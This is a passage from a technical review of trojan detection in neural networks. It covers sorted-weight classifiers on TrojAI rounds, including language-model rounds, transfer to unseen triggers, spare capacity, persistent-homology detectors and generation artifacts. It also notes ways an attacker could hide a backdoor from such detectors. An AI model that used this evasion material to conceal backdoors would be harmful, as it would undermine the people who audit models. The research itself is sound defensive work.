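| Sorted, no reference, no normalisation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Best rival on the leaderboard | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

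Reference subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. It made no difference in the two lava rounds, whose networks started from random weights and so had no common reference. Selecting arrays helped most in rounds 15 and 16, where it raised the AUC by 0.06 and 0.07. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. With 192 test networks, as in round 13, an AUC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about ±0.05, although testing every version on the same networks removes some of that noise.

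Among the sorted versions without a reference network, normalisation raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 in rounds 11, 15 and 16 and made almost no difference in the other rounds. Huster and colleagues considered it most effective when combined with subtraction, but the table doesn't show whether this is true, because every version that subtracted a reference also normalised.

The effect of sorting also depends on the other steps. In round 15, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81 when the method subtracted a reference, but had practically no effect without subtraction. With subtraction and sorting but a single scale for the whole network instead of one per array, the AUC was 0.95. Scaling each array separately may hide which arrays changed most. A detector may not need that information if it has each weight's position, but sorting removes the positions too.

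Every version failed in round 13, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. The base version's cross-entropy was 1.14, far worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the training and test networks, including their triggers, though no such difference appears in NIST's documentation. A shortage of training networks cannot be the whole explanation, because the method had about 40 for each architecture in both rounds 13 and 15, and it reached an AUC of 0.97 in round 15.

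### Sorting the weights

Sorting gives every network the same arrangement of weights, whatever the order of its neurons. Consider three small layers, each with two neurons (rows) and two inputs (columns):

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.3\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&-0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2\\0.8&-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

$Y$ is $X$ with its neurons swapped, so the two layers can belong to networks that behave identically. Flattening them gives $(0.1,-0.3,0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.8,0.2,0.1,-0.3)$, which differ at every position. Sorting either vector gives $(-0.3,0.1,0.2,0.8)$. But flattening and sorting $Z$ gives the same result, even though its neurons compute something different. Sorting keeps the four values but discards which input and neuron each one connects.

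A sorted array has the minimum first, the median in the middle and the maximum last, so the detector works with something like a very detailed version of the ICSI team's weight statistics. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting along only some dimensions, using singular vectors, and matching neurons across networks before comparing them, but none of these reliably beat a plain sort.

Besides removing the effect of neuron order, sorting moves extreme weights to the ends of the list. Suppose each trojan enlarges one weight, but its position and sign vary from network to network. A linear classifier on unsorted weights then finds little, because no single position is consistently higher or lower in trojaned networks. After sorting, the enlarged weight always lands near one end, which raises the last entries or lowers the first ones. An improvement from sorting therefore does not prove that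 neuron order was the only obstacle.

Huster and colleagues compared sorted and unsorted weights on networks from TrojAI's round 11 and from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition. For each of the challenge's four tasks, they had 250 labelled networks, half of them trojaned, and repeatedly held out a tenth for testing.

| Source | Architecture | Task | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
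|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge | Small convolutional network | MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge | Residual network | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | Residual network | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | Vision transformer | GTSRB traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11 | MobileNet | Image classification | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | ResNet | Image classification | 1.00 | 0.80 |
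| Round 11 | Vision transformer | Image classification | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs are large. The competition's results also suggest that a detector can work without positions. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning detection team computed simple summary statistics for each layer, which worked well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks.

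The losses in round 11 are less certain because they conflict with the leaderboard, where the sorted version scored 0.99 over all three architectures together. On the separate architectures, it scored only 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81. With half of each architecture's networks trojaned, a detector with those scores could not exceed an overall AUC of about 0.96 on the same test set, even if it ranked every pair of networks from different architectures correctly. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different test networks or different runs. Because the leaderboard shows no loss from sorting in round 11, the clearest loss on hidden fine-tuned networks is the one in round 15, which depended on how the method scaled the weights.

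Networks trained from scratch generally need their weights sorted, but the lava rounds are an exception. Unsorted weights scored 1.00 and 0.89 there, matching or slightly beating sorted ones. The useful weights may have been in places where the task fixes the order, such as the network's outputs, one for each possible action. Or the trojaned networks' weights may have shifted in the same direction throughout an array. If every weight in an array were higher by 0.1 standard deviations, a single weight would have an AUC of only 0.53, but the sum of 1,000 such weights, if they varied independently, would have an AUC of 0.99. Reordering the neurons would not change that sum.

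A shift of this kind might also explain the unsorted score of 1.00 on CIFAR-100. Huster and colleagues describe the 2022 challenge's networks as starting from random weights, but Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned the trojaned ones from clean networks. This extra training could have shifted some weights whether or not it added a trojan. Such a shift cannot fully explain the result, because the CIFAR-10 networks went through the same procedure and the detector scored only 0.71 on them without sorting. Finding the cause would require checking which 1,000 weights the detector selected on CIFAR-100 and whether extra training on clean data shifts the same ones.

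### A trigger the detector has not seen

A detector might learn to recognise the effects of one trigger instead of trojans in general. To test this, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Some were five-layer convolutional networks, and others were three-layer fully connected networks. The two triggers were a checkerboard that changes the image only slightly in total and a watermark that changes no single pixel by much. Both worked on practically every image, and average accuracy on clean images was the same with and without a trojan.

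The researchers then trained the detector on clean networks and networks with one trigger, and tested it on other clean networks and networks with the other trigger.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
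| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the detector transferred well in both directions, so it had learned more than the effects of one pattern. Without sorting, it was close to chance in three of the four tests. This is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar triggers, because the detector also did poorly with unsorted weights on these networks when the trigger was familiar.

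The result does not rule out an artifact of how the networks were generated. If the trojaned networks also differed from the clean ones in some other way, such as training on more images, that difference could have been the same for both triggers and transferred just as well. Clean networks trained on images with the same patterns but correct labels would be a better comparison. The experiment also changed only the trigger and kept the architecture, the task and the people who trained the networks the same, whereas a buyer would face much more variety.

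### Larger networks and simpler tasks

Reese and colleagues argue that trojans are harder to find in networks with more capacity than their task requires, because a trojan can consist of small changes scattered across many redundant weights. In a network that needs all its weights for its main task, the same trojan has to change some of them noticeably.

For example, suppose one input to a linear classifier is always zero in ordinary data. The weight on that input has no effect on normal accuracy, so an attacker can set it to 10 and use a trigger that sets the input to 1. A weight of 10 would be conspicuous, but with 1,000 such inputs, the attacker could get the same effect on the output by adding 0.01 to each of their weights and using a trigger that sets all of the inputs to 1.

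*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a theoretical paper, formalises the idea of spare capacity as "memorization capacity", roughly the extent to which a learner can memorise irrelevant, unusual examples with arbitrary labels. The paper proves that, within its formal framework, this quantity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable to trojans. Memorization capacity depends on the data, the changes an attacker can make and the set of functions the learner can choose from, so a parameter count is only a rough substitute. The theorem is about whether an attacker can insert a trojan and does not address whether a defender can find one in the weights.

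The ICSI team varied network size while keeping the dataset and type of trigger fixed, and found that their weight statistics became less accurate as the networks grew. Their explanation is that a large network can combine many subtle weight changes into one strong signal, whereas a small one needs larger individual changes.

A calculation supports the second half of this explanation. Suppose a trigger has to raise a neuron's input by 1, and each of the neuron's $n$ incoming connections carries a signal of 1 when the trigger is present. The attacker can achieve this by adding $1/n$ to every weight. Since a neuron's initial weights typically have a standard deviation of around $1/\sqrt n$, this moves each weight by only $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, which is 0.32 for 10 connections and 0.03 for 1,000.

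If the weights vary independently among clean networks, however, the total evidence stays the same. A detector that knew which weights to add up could detect the change equally well in both cases, because 1,000 small shifts add up to the same signal, relative to the noise, as 10 larger ones. But it becomes harder to learn which weights to add up from a limited number of examples. The ICSI team's result may therefore be partly an effect of the training set, and Reese and colleagues list this as a confounder. Larger networks yield more features, which require more training networks to avoid overfitting. Architecture is another confounder, since they suspect that trojans are easier to see in ResNet-like designs than in VGG-like ones. A cleaner test would widen a single architecture in steps and give the detector more training networks at each step.

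Detection improved with more training networks in Round 9, which combined three language tasks with three architectures. The round provided only about 23 training networks for each combination, and many of the resulting detectors were poor. After the organisers released the test networks, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set, bringing the number to about 93. On the holdout set, every detector then had an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT networks than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues see this as support for the capacity argument, but the three architectures also differ in other ways, such as pretraining. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training networks, although 20 were enough to exceed 0.95 on Fashion-MNIST with sorting.

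Round 13 was also designed to examine the effect of spare capacity, along with that of new kinds of images. Majurski (2023) announced in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* that the round's object detectors had more spare capacity than ones trained on COCO, the collection of photographs used in round 10. The AUC of Huster and colleagues' method fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13, as the capacity argument would predict.

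But NIST changed much more than spare capacity between the two rounds. Round 13 used aerial photographs as well as artificial traffic signs on street scenes, some of which came from a video game. It had three architectures instead of two, and some triggers worked only under certain conditions. The number of training networks per architecture fell from 72 to about 40. Trigger inversion did almost as well in round 13 as in round 10, so the trojans were still detectable from the networks' behaviour. However, the comparison cannot show whether spare capacity was what hid them from weight analysis.

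Greater capacity may even help some behavioural tests. *ProP* (2024) describes a detector that perturbs the signals passing through a network and checks whether the network's outputs concentrate on one class. The detector gives each network a "benign score", which should be close to zero if the network is trojaned. For four trojaned traffic-sign networks of increasing capacity, the scores were 0.253, 0.066, 0.015 and 0.003, so the trojan became easier to recognise as capacity grew. This is limited evidence, since it covers only four networks and one type of attack. The result is compatible with the ICSI team's, because a larger network could learn a trojan more thoroughly while changing each weight less.

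Huster and colleagues draw on the capacity argument to suggest a defence of using networks no larger than the task requires. A buyer could ask for this when ordering a network, but nobody has tested whether it makes trojans easier to find. It would also be of little use to someone who adapts a large public network to a narrow task, because such a network has spare capacity from the start.

### Measuring how much of a network is in use

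The TrojAI final report has a section on model capacity and trojan detection accuracy. Its two sets of experiments measure how much of its capacity a network uses, on the theory that a trojan should leave less capacity unused. Neither set tests how detection accuracy changes with capacity.

The first used small networks that separate blue and orange dots in a plane. For each dot, the researchers recorded which neurons in a layer had a positive output. A layer of eight neurons has $2^8=256$ possible on-off patterns, or "states". The fewer states a class uses, the higher the layer's inefficiency for that class. With two classes and eight neurons, the measure is

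$$D=\log_2\frac{256}{2}-H=7-H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the states in bits. If every dot of a class produces the same state, $H$ is 0 and the inefficiency is 7. If the dots are spread evenly over 16 states, $H$ is 4 and the inefficiency is 3.

The researchers compared clean and trojaned networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons. For two trojans of different sizes, the trojaned network's inefficiency was more than 0.45 lower than the clean network's for one class and more than 0.70 higher for the other. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the trojan. However, inefficiency also varied when the same network was retrained from new random starts, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46. The difference between two separately trained networks could therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.65 even with no trojan, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The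 method also needs clean data and a clean network for comparison.

The second set of experiments applied a similar measure to four ResNet-101 networks that classify 17 kinds of traffic sign. One was clean, and three were trojaned with photographic filters or polygons as triggers. The researchers measured activity at 286 points in each network. For 2,500 images, this took about 24 minutes and 141 gigabytes of memory. Some levels of use, mostly in early layers, appeared in all three trojaned networks but not in the clean one.

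One clean network is too few to show how unusual those levels are, and each network had learned a different set of signs. Some early layers also used fewer states on images with the "Kelvin" filter, a trigger that reduces an image to earthy colours, than on ordinary images. Less varied images could have this effect in any network, even one without a trojan. Running the filtered images through the clean network would show how much of the drop comes from the filter alone.

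## Topological summaries of neuron connectivity

A trojan must carry a signal from the trigger to the output, so it may cause neurons to respond together that would otherwise respond separately. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in the correlations among a network's neurons. (They are not the Zheng and colleagues who removed trojans by zeroing channels.) Although the weights determine how neurons respond, the detector has to run the network on images and read the activations, so it is not a pure weight test.

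### From correlations to pieces and loops

The detector works in seven steps:

1. Run $n$ images through the network and record the $n$ activations of each neuron.
2. Compute the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between every pair of neurons, including pairs with no direct connection.
3. Turn each correlation into a distance, $d_{ij}=1-\rho_{ij}$, so that neurons that respond alike are close together.
4. Raise a threshold from zero and connect two neurons once the threshold reaches their distance. When three neurons are all connected to one another, fill in the triangle between them.
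5. Record the threshold at which each connected piece or loop appears (its birth) and the threshold at which it disappears (its death).
6. Summarise the births and deaths in 12 numbers, including the average death of the pieces and the longest life of any loop.
7. Train a small neural network to separate clean from trojaned networks using these numbers.

Steps 4 and 5 use persistent homology. A piece dies when it merges with an older piece, and a loop dies when triangles fill it in. The "persistence" of a piece or loop is the difference between its death and its birth. The full list of births and deaths is the network's persistence diagram.

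If four neurons form a ring, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 between opposite pairs, the distances are 0.4 between neighbours and 0.7 between opposite pairs.

| Threshold | Connections | Separate pieces | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 0.4 to just below 0.7 | The four sides of the ring | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and above | The sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

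At 0.4, three pieces die by merging into the fourth, and a loop is born. At 0.7, the diagonals complete the triangles and the loop dies. The average death of the three pieces is 0.4, and the loop has a persistence of 0.3.

The same four neurons show how a shortcut could create a loop. Suppose they belong to four successive layers and each responds only to the one before it. If neighbours correlate at 0.6, neurons two layers apart correlate at about $0.6^2=0.36$, and the first and last at about $0.6^3=0.22$. No loop forms, because neurons two layers apart connect before the first and last do, creating triangles that fill the gap. A shortcut that raises the correlation between the first and last neurons to 0.6 connects them before those triangles form, which creates a loop.

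Unlike most weight features, these summaries do not change when someone reorders or rescales neurons. Reordering leaves the set of distances the same. Rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies all its activations by the same positive number, which does not affect its correlations. An attacker could still alter the summaries without changing the network's outputs, for example by giving unused neurons random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.

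### The shortcut explanation

Zheng and colleagues first compared 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet-18 networks trained on handwritten digits. They gave all the networks the same mixture of clean and triggered images, which a defender could not do without knowing the trigger. In the trojaned networks, pieces merged at smaller distances on average, and the longest-lived loop lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 99% level in a t-test, which compares the averages of two groups.

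Zheng and colleagues then traced the neurons that made up the longest-lived loops. In trojaned networks, these loops often included a strong correlation between a neuron in an early layer and one in a late layer. Such links were very rare in clean networks. They propose that early layers detect the trigger, because it is a small local pattern, and that the final answer then depends heavily on this detection. They compare the resulting shortcut to a reflex arc, the nerve pathway that produces a reflex.

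Zheng and colleagues tested the explanation by counting how many layers separated the two neurons in each candidate shortcut, this time using only triggered images. For the pieces, they took the 1,000 connections in each network that merged pieces last. These spanned more layers in trojaned networks ($p \leq 0.001$). For the loops, they took the longest connection in each of the 500 most persistent loops. These were also longer on average in trojaned networks, but the evidence was weaker ($p=0.017$), and they found clearly long shortcuts in only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks.

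Loop shortcuts in 10 of 70 networks cannot explain accurate detection. If those 10 stood out from every clean network and the other 60 looked like clean ones, shortcut length would give an AUC of about 0.57. The full detector reached 0.97 on networks of this kind, so it must rely mostly on something else, perhaps the generally stronger correlations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that learning the trigger activates more neurons, which would make neurons more likely to correlate through intermediate ones. This explanation does not require a direct route from early to late layers.

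Weight-based evidence for shortcuts is also mixed. The shortcut test in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* missed local patch triggers, the kind that led Zheng and colleagues to expect shortcuts. Transformers may handle patches differently from convolutional networks, so this result is a reason not to generalise the shortcut explanation, but it doesn't refute it.

### What the proofs establish

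Zheng and colleagues support the experiments with two formal results. In the first, they construct a clean network and a trojaned one that have different persistence diagrams. The inputs form four clusters, identified by the signs of two coordinates. The first sign determines the correct class, and a positive second sign is the trigger, which reverses the label. The trojaned network therefore has to combine both signs, while the first is enough for the clean network.

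Both networks have two hidden layers of four neurons, and each neuron outputs either 0 or 1. In the clean network, every neuron copies the first sign or its opposite, so the neurons form two tight groups and no loop. In the trojaned network, the first layer has one neuron for each possible sign of each coordinate, and the second has one for each of the four combinations. Each combination neuron correlates with the two sign neurons it depends on, so the eight neurons form a ring. When half the inputs have the trigger, the loop is born at about 0.42 and dies at about 1.33. (Distances can exceed 1 because correlations can be negative.)

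The paper gives the distance between the two diagrams as at least 0.9, which matches the loop's persistence of 0.91. But its own definition of distance counts an unmatched loop at half its persistence, which would give a smaller but still nonzero distance of about 0.46.

The more important limitation is that the proof compares only two particular networks. Replacing only the final layer of the trojaned network with one that uses only the first sign would produce a clean network whose hidden neurons have the same persistence diagram. The result therefore shows that a trojaned network can have a loop that some clean network lacks, but not that a loop indicates a trojan.

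The second result concerns how many inputs the method needs. For $N$ networks with at most $m$ neurons each, it is enough to use

$$n\ge\frac{16R^6\left(\ln N+2\ln m+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{r^4\varepsilon^2}$$

inputs per network. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated diagram is then within $\varepsilon$ of the diagram that unlimited inputs would give. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If the correlation uses products of activations, it also assumes that no product exceeds $R$ in size and that every neuron's average squared activation is at least $r$. The last condition rules out neurons that never activate.

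The guarantee can require a very large number of inputs. For 140 networks of 1,496 neurons, with $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 36,000 inputs per network if $r=1$ and 361 million if $r=0.1$. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound covers the worst case.

The proof relies on a stability property that prevents any birth or death from moving by more than the largest error in a correlation. If every correlation in the four-neuron ring could be off by up to 0.05, the loop's persistence would still be between 0.2 and 0.4. Zheng and colleagues conclude that, with enough inputs, a gap between the estimated diagrams probably reflects a real gap between the networks. This is reasonable, but a real gap could still come from some other difference in how the two groups were trained.

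### Detection without triggered images

A defender does not have the triggered images used in the first experiments. The practical detector therefore starts with a few clean images and makes many copies of each, setting one randomly chosen pixel in each copy to a random value. It does not try to find or reproduce the trigger. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two groups with these inputs and again found significant differences.

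They then tested the detector on five collections of their own. The main attack added a mark shaped like a reversed lambda to a random corner of images from one class and changed their labels to another class, with 20% poisoning. The first four collections had 140 LeNet-5 and 120 ResNet-18 networks for digits, and 120 ResNet-18 and 120 DenseNet-121 networks for CIFAR-10, with half of each group trojaned. Clean and trojaned networks had the same average accuracy on clean images, 99% for digits and 84% for CIFAR-10. The fifth collection had 54 clean and 57 trojaned ResNet-32 networks and used a "label-consistent" attack, which alters training images without changing their labels.

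The researchers also used networks from the first TrojAI round, which classify artificial traffic signs into five classes. The trigger was a random polygon on 5–50% of the training images. Each network came with about 200 clean images.

The detector was compared with four other methods. Neural Cleanse is a trigger-inversion method. DFTND compares a network's internal responses to clean images with its responses to images altered to mislead it. Universal litmus patterns are artificial images optimised so that clean and trojaned networks respond to them differently. The fourth, a simple correlation baseline, used the five largest singular values of the correlation matrix and its Frobenius norm after thresholding at three levels.

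The table gives the average AUC over five random splits of each collection. Methods that needed training were trained on 80% of the networks and tested on the other 20%.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | Litmus patterns | Simple correlations | Topological detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Digits, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
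| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent attack | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | – | 0.87 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | – | 0.69 |

The topological features clearly beat the simple correlation baseline on the first four collections. But the baseline was also perfect on the label-consistent attack, so detecting those trojans did not require topology. In that collection, the training images differed between the groups because the attack blended and marked some of them. A difference this easy to detect could come from the altered images as well as from the trojan.

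It is also unclear how much the loops contribute. The average death of the pieces is the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, the set of connections that joins all the neurons with the smallest total length. An ordinary clustering algorithm can compute this without looking for loops or triangles. Zheng and colleagues don't report separate scores for pieces and loops, and the singular values and norms in their baseline are not a close substitute for the average death. Testing a detector that uses only the pieces would show whether the loops improve detection enough to justify the extra computation.

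Each test set had only 24 networks, a fifth of the 120. If half of them were trojaned, an AUC of 0.97 means the detector misordered about 4 of the 144 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Repeating the division five times reduces the effect of a lucky split, but it reuses the same 120 networks, which the same people made with the same trigger shape. Scores were lower on the TrojAI networks, which had more varied triggers. This suggests that some of the accuracy on the home-made collections came from how similar their networks were.

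### Would clean networks with shortcuts look the same?

The shortcut explanation does not easily account for the practical detector's success. If a trojan's pathway is active only when the trigger is present, clean images with one altered pixel should not activate it. One possibility is that fragments of the trigger activate the pathway weakly. Changing a single corner pixel might do this for a corner mark, but it seems less likely for a large polygon. Another possibility is that poisoning changes how the whole network processes ordinary images. The detector would then be detecting a side effect of training that a different attack might not produce.

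In the main experiments, the clean networks were trained on clean images and the trojaned ones on a mixture of clean and triggered images. As in Huster and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar triggers, no clean network was trained on triggered images with correct labels. Including such images would make the comparison stricter, and it would be stricter still to give the trigger pattern a legitimate meaning, for example by making it a separate class. A clean network would then need a strong route from the pattern to an output, despite having no trojan.

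Clean networks may also learn shortcuts by accident. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cows by their grassy backgrounds. Early neurons that respond to green texture could correlate strongly with late neurons for "cow", much as trigger detectors would with neurons for the target class. The clean digit networks are a weak test of this possibility, because digits on a plain background offer few such shortcuts. The comparison with clean networks would be more informative for photographs, which offer many more.

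### The choice of inputs and neurons

Correlations depend on the images as well as on the network. Suppose two neurons have unrelated activity with a variance of 1 on ordinary images, and the trigger raises both activations by 2. If a share $q$ of the inputs carries the trigger, their correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{4q(1-q)}{1+4q(1-q)}$$

The distance between the neurons is therefore 0.5 when half the inputs have the trigger, 0.84 when 5% do and 1 when none do. The network is the same in all three cases, so a detector has to use the same mixture of inputs for every network it compares.

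The distance is also 1 when every input has the trigger, because the trigger then no longer varies. This complicates the shortcut-length tests, which used only triggered images. Correlations there must reflect other variation, such as which corner holds the mark, unless the method uses a version of correlation that does not subtract each neuron's average. The 2021 preprint gives Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average, as an example, but the formula in the published version also allows versions that do not. In those versions, two neurons that are always active count as strongly correlated even if their activity hardly changes.

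Comparing inputs is harder for the TrojAI networks because each came with its own images and set of traffic signs. Differences in the signs may cause some of the variation in the networks' diagrams. A buyer would have the same problem with networks trained for different tasks.

The choice of neurons also matters, because the number of possible triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons. In their speed tests, Zheng and colleagues used 1,496 neurons per network, which gives 557 million possible triangles. The calculation averaged 28 seconds per network and took at most about two and a half minutes, on a single processor core in a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. The 4,800 convolutional channels of a ResNet-18 would give 18 billion triangles, even with only one value per channel. Large networks therefore require sampling or some other simplification.

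The stability property does not apply when neurons are left out. Removing one neuron from the four-neuron ring destroys the loop, so its persistence falls from 0.3 to zero. If the method keeps a random third of a network's neurons, it keeps all four neurons of a particular loop only about 1% of the time. Real networks often have several neurons with similar responses, which may replace the missing ones, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how their scores vary with the sample of neurons.

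### Later results on the same networks

Reese and colleagues' description of the topological detector in TrojAI's final report gives no score for it. A score there would not be independent confirmation, because Chao Chen worked on both the detector and the report. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) separately tested two of the rival methods, Neural Cleanse and litmus patterns, on networks from the same TrojAI round. They also tested K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method that concentrates its search on the most promising target classes.

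Their own method, like the topological detector, uses activations. It looks for components that several networks share, using a decomposition similar to their earlier independent vector analysis but applied to final-layer activations instead of weights. It flags a network whose component correlates significantly with that of a known trojaned network. The table compares the published AUCs. Where there are two values, the first is for the round's test set and the second for its holdout set.

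| Method | Source of the score | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topological detector | Zheng and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Neural Cleanse | Zheng and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Neural Cleanse | Hossain and Oates (2024) | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Litmus patterns | Zheng and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Litmus patterns | Hossain and Oates (2024) | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
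| K-Arm | Hossain and Oates (2024) | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Shared activation components | Hossain and Oates (2024) | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

Both competing methods scored much higher in the later study. Zheng and colleagues had run Neural Cleanse with its default settings and had shortened the training of the litmus patterns to save time, which may have lowered the scores. The two studies also divided the networks differently, so small differences between their scores mean little. The topological detector's 0.87 on ResNet-50 still matches the best methods, but its 0.69 on DenseNet-121 is below all the later scores in the table. Its large advantage on TrojAI networks therefore seems to have come partly from the competing methods' low scores in the earlier study.

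TrojAI researchers also applied persistent homology to trigger inversion, where a method called TopoTrigger favours reconstructed triggers with few separate pieces.

### Homology computed directly from weights

Persistent homology can also work without any inputs. In *Neural Persistence* (2018), Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues apply it to the weights between two successive layers. They treat the neurons as points and the weights as connections, and use the result to measure a network's complexity. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, set out the calculation. It takes the absolute value of every weight and divides it by the largest absolute weight in the network, so each connection has a strength $w$ between 0 and 1. Connections then appear from strongest to weakest, and the calculation keeps only those that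 join separate pieces. If $T$ is the set of connections it keeps, a common version of the measure is

$$\mathrm{NP}=\sqrt{1+\sum_{w\in T}(1-w)^2}$$

Connections run only between the two layers, so three neurons can never form a triangle. A loop is therefore never filled in, and the measure uses only the connected components.

In the toy sign classifier, the largest weight is 3, so the hidden layer's connections have strengths of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The two strong connections and one weak one join all four neurons, which gives a neural persistence of $\sqrt{1+1/9+1/9+4/9}=1.29$. Reordering the neurons does not change this value, but rescaling the first hidden neuron by 10, as before, raises it to 1.44. Neural persistence is therefore not protected against rescaling, unlike correlations.

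Girrbach and colleagues trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers, along with 60 single-layer classifiers, to examine what neural persistence captures. In the single-layer classifiers, it depended on the variance of the weights and on how much the large weights were concentrated in certain rows or columns. Within each dataset, the logarithm of the variance alone explained about 99% of the differences in neural persistence. The later layers of deep networks had no relevant concentration of large weights, so neural persistence was roughly equivalent to the variance there. For trojan detection, it would therefore add little to the standard deviations that the ICSI team already computes for every layer.

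Girrbach and colleagues propose an alternative, deep graph persistence, which follows paths through the whole network. This is closer to the shortcut idea, because a trojan needs an effective route from the trigger to the target class. The method defines a path's strength as that of its weakest connection and keeps the strongest path between each input and each output. In the toy classifier, the path from the first input to "speed limit" through the first hidden neuron has weights 2 and 3, so its strength before any standardisation is 2. But the same rescaling changes the weights to 20 and 0.3, so the strength falls to 0.3. Using the product of the weights along each path would avoid this problem, because rescaling doesn't change the product.

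Girrbach and colleagues used deep graph persistence to detect corrupted images, not trojans. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise uses persistent homology to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data. Both methods test the inputs to a network that the user already trusts. Because a trojan detector tests the network itself, its designer also needs to know how much these summaries vary among clean networks.

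## Telling trojan signals from artifacts of model generation

Every detector described so far was scored on clean and trojaned networks that researchers made for the purpose. Any consistent difference between the two groups can raise a detector's score. A difference that comes from how the researchers produced the networks, rather than from the trojan, is a generation artifact.

### An invented artifact and four checks

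Suppose a research group trains its clean networks for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and its trojaned networks for 20. Weights often keep growing during training, because a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can lower the cross-entropy loss further by making its scores larger. Say the norm of one layer averages 10.0 in the clean networks and 10.3 in the trojaned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A detector that flags every norm above 10.15 would label 93% of the networks correctly, with an AUC of 0.98, and would do equally well on held-out networks generated by the same script. But it detects only longer training, so it would also flag 93% of the clean networks from a supplier that trained every network for 20 epochs.

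Such a difference can arise even when both groups are trained with the same settings. Many scripts stop training once the loss stops improving, and a network that learns a trojan as well as its ordinary task may take longer to reach that point. In that case the trojan does cause the longer training, but the norm is still a poor signal, because a clean network with a difficult dataset would also train for longer, and an attacker could stop early.

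Discarding failed networks can have a similar effect. In several rounds, TrojAI's organisers kept a trojaned network only if its trojan worked well enough. Suppose they trained half of each group at a high learning rate (the size of the training steps) and half at a low one, and the trojan worked well enough in 80% of the networks trained at the high rate but only 40% of those trained at the low rate. Two-thirds of the trojaned networks they kept would then have been trained at the high rate, compared with half of the clean ones. A detector could exploit this difference even though the script treated both groups alike.

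Four checks help to separate artifacts from trojan signals:

- Match the training settings. Compare clean and trojaned networks that have the same architecture, learning rate and number of epochs. In the invented example, the AUC falls to 0.5.
- Give the clean networks the same fine-tuning. If the trojaned networks started as clean ones and received extra training, the clean group needs the same amount of it, ideally on the same images with correct labels. A signal that survives comes from more than extra training or exposure to the trigger pattern.
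- Test on triggers that were absent from the detector's training set, as Huster and colleagues did with their checkerboard and watermark. This would not expose the artifact in the example, where every trojaned network trains for 20 epochs whatever its trigger.
- Test on networks from another generator, meaning other people's software, data and training recipe. Success is strong evidence for a trojan signal. Failure is ambiguous, because a real signal can also change from one dataset or architecture to another.

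Even a signal that passes all these checks may fail against a determined attacker, who can train a trojaned network to keep any known feature within its normal range.

### Running detectors on other rounds

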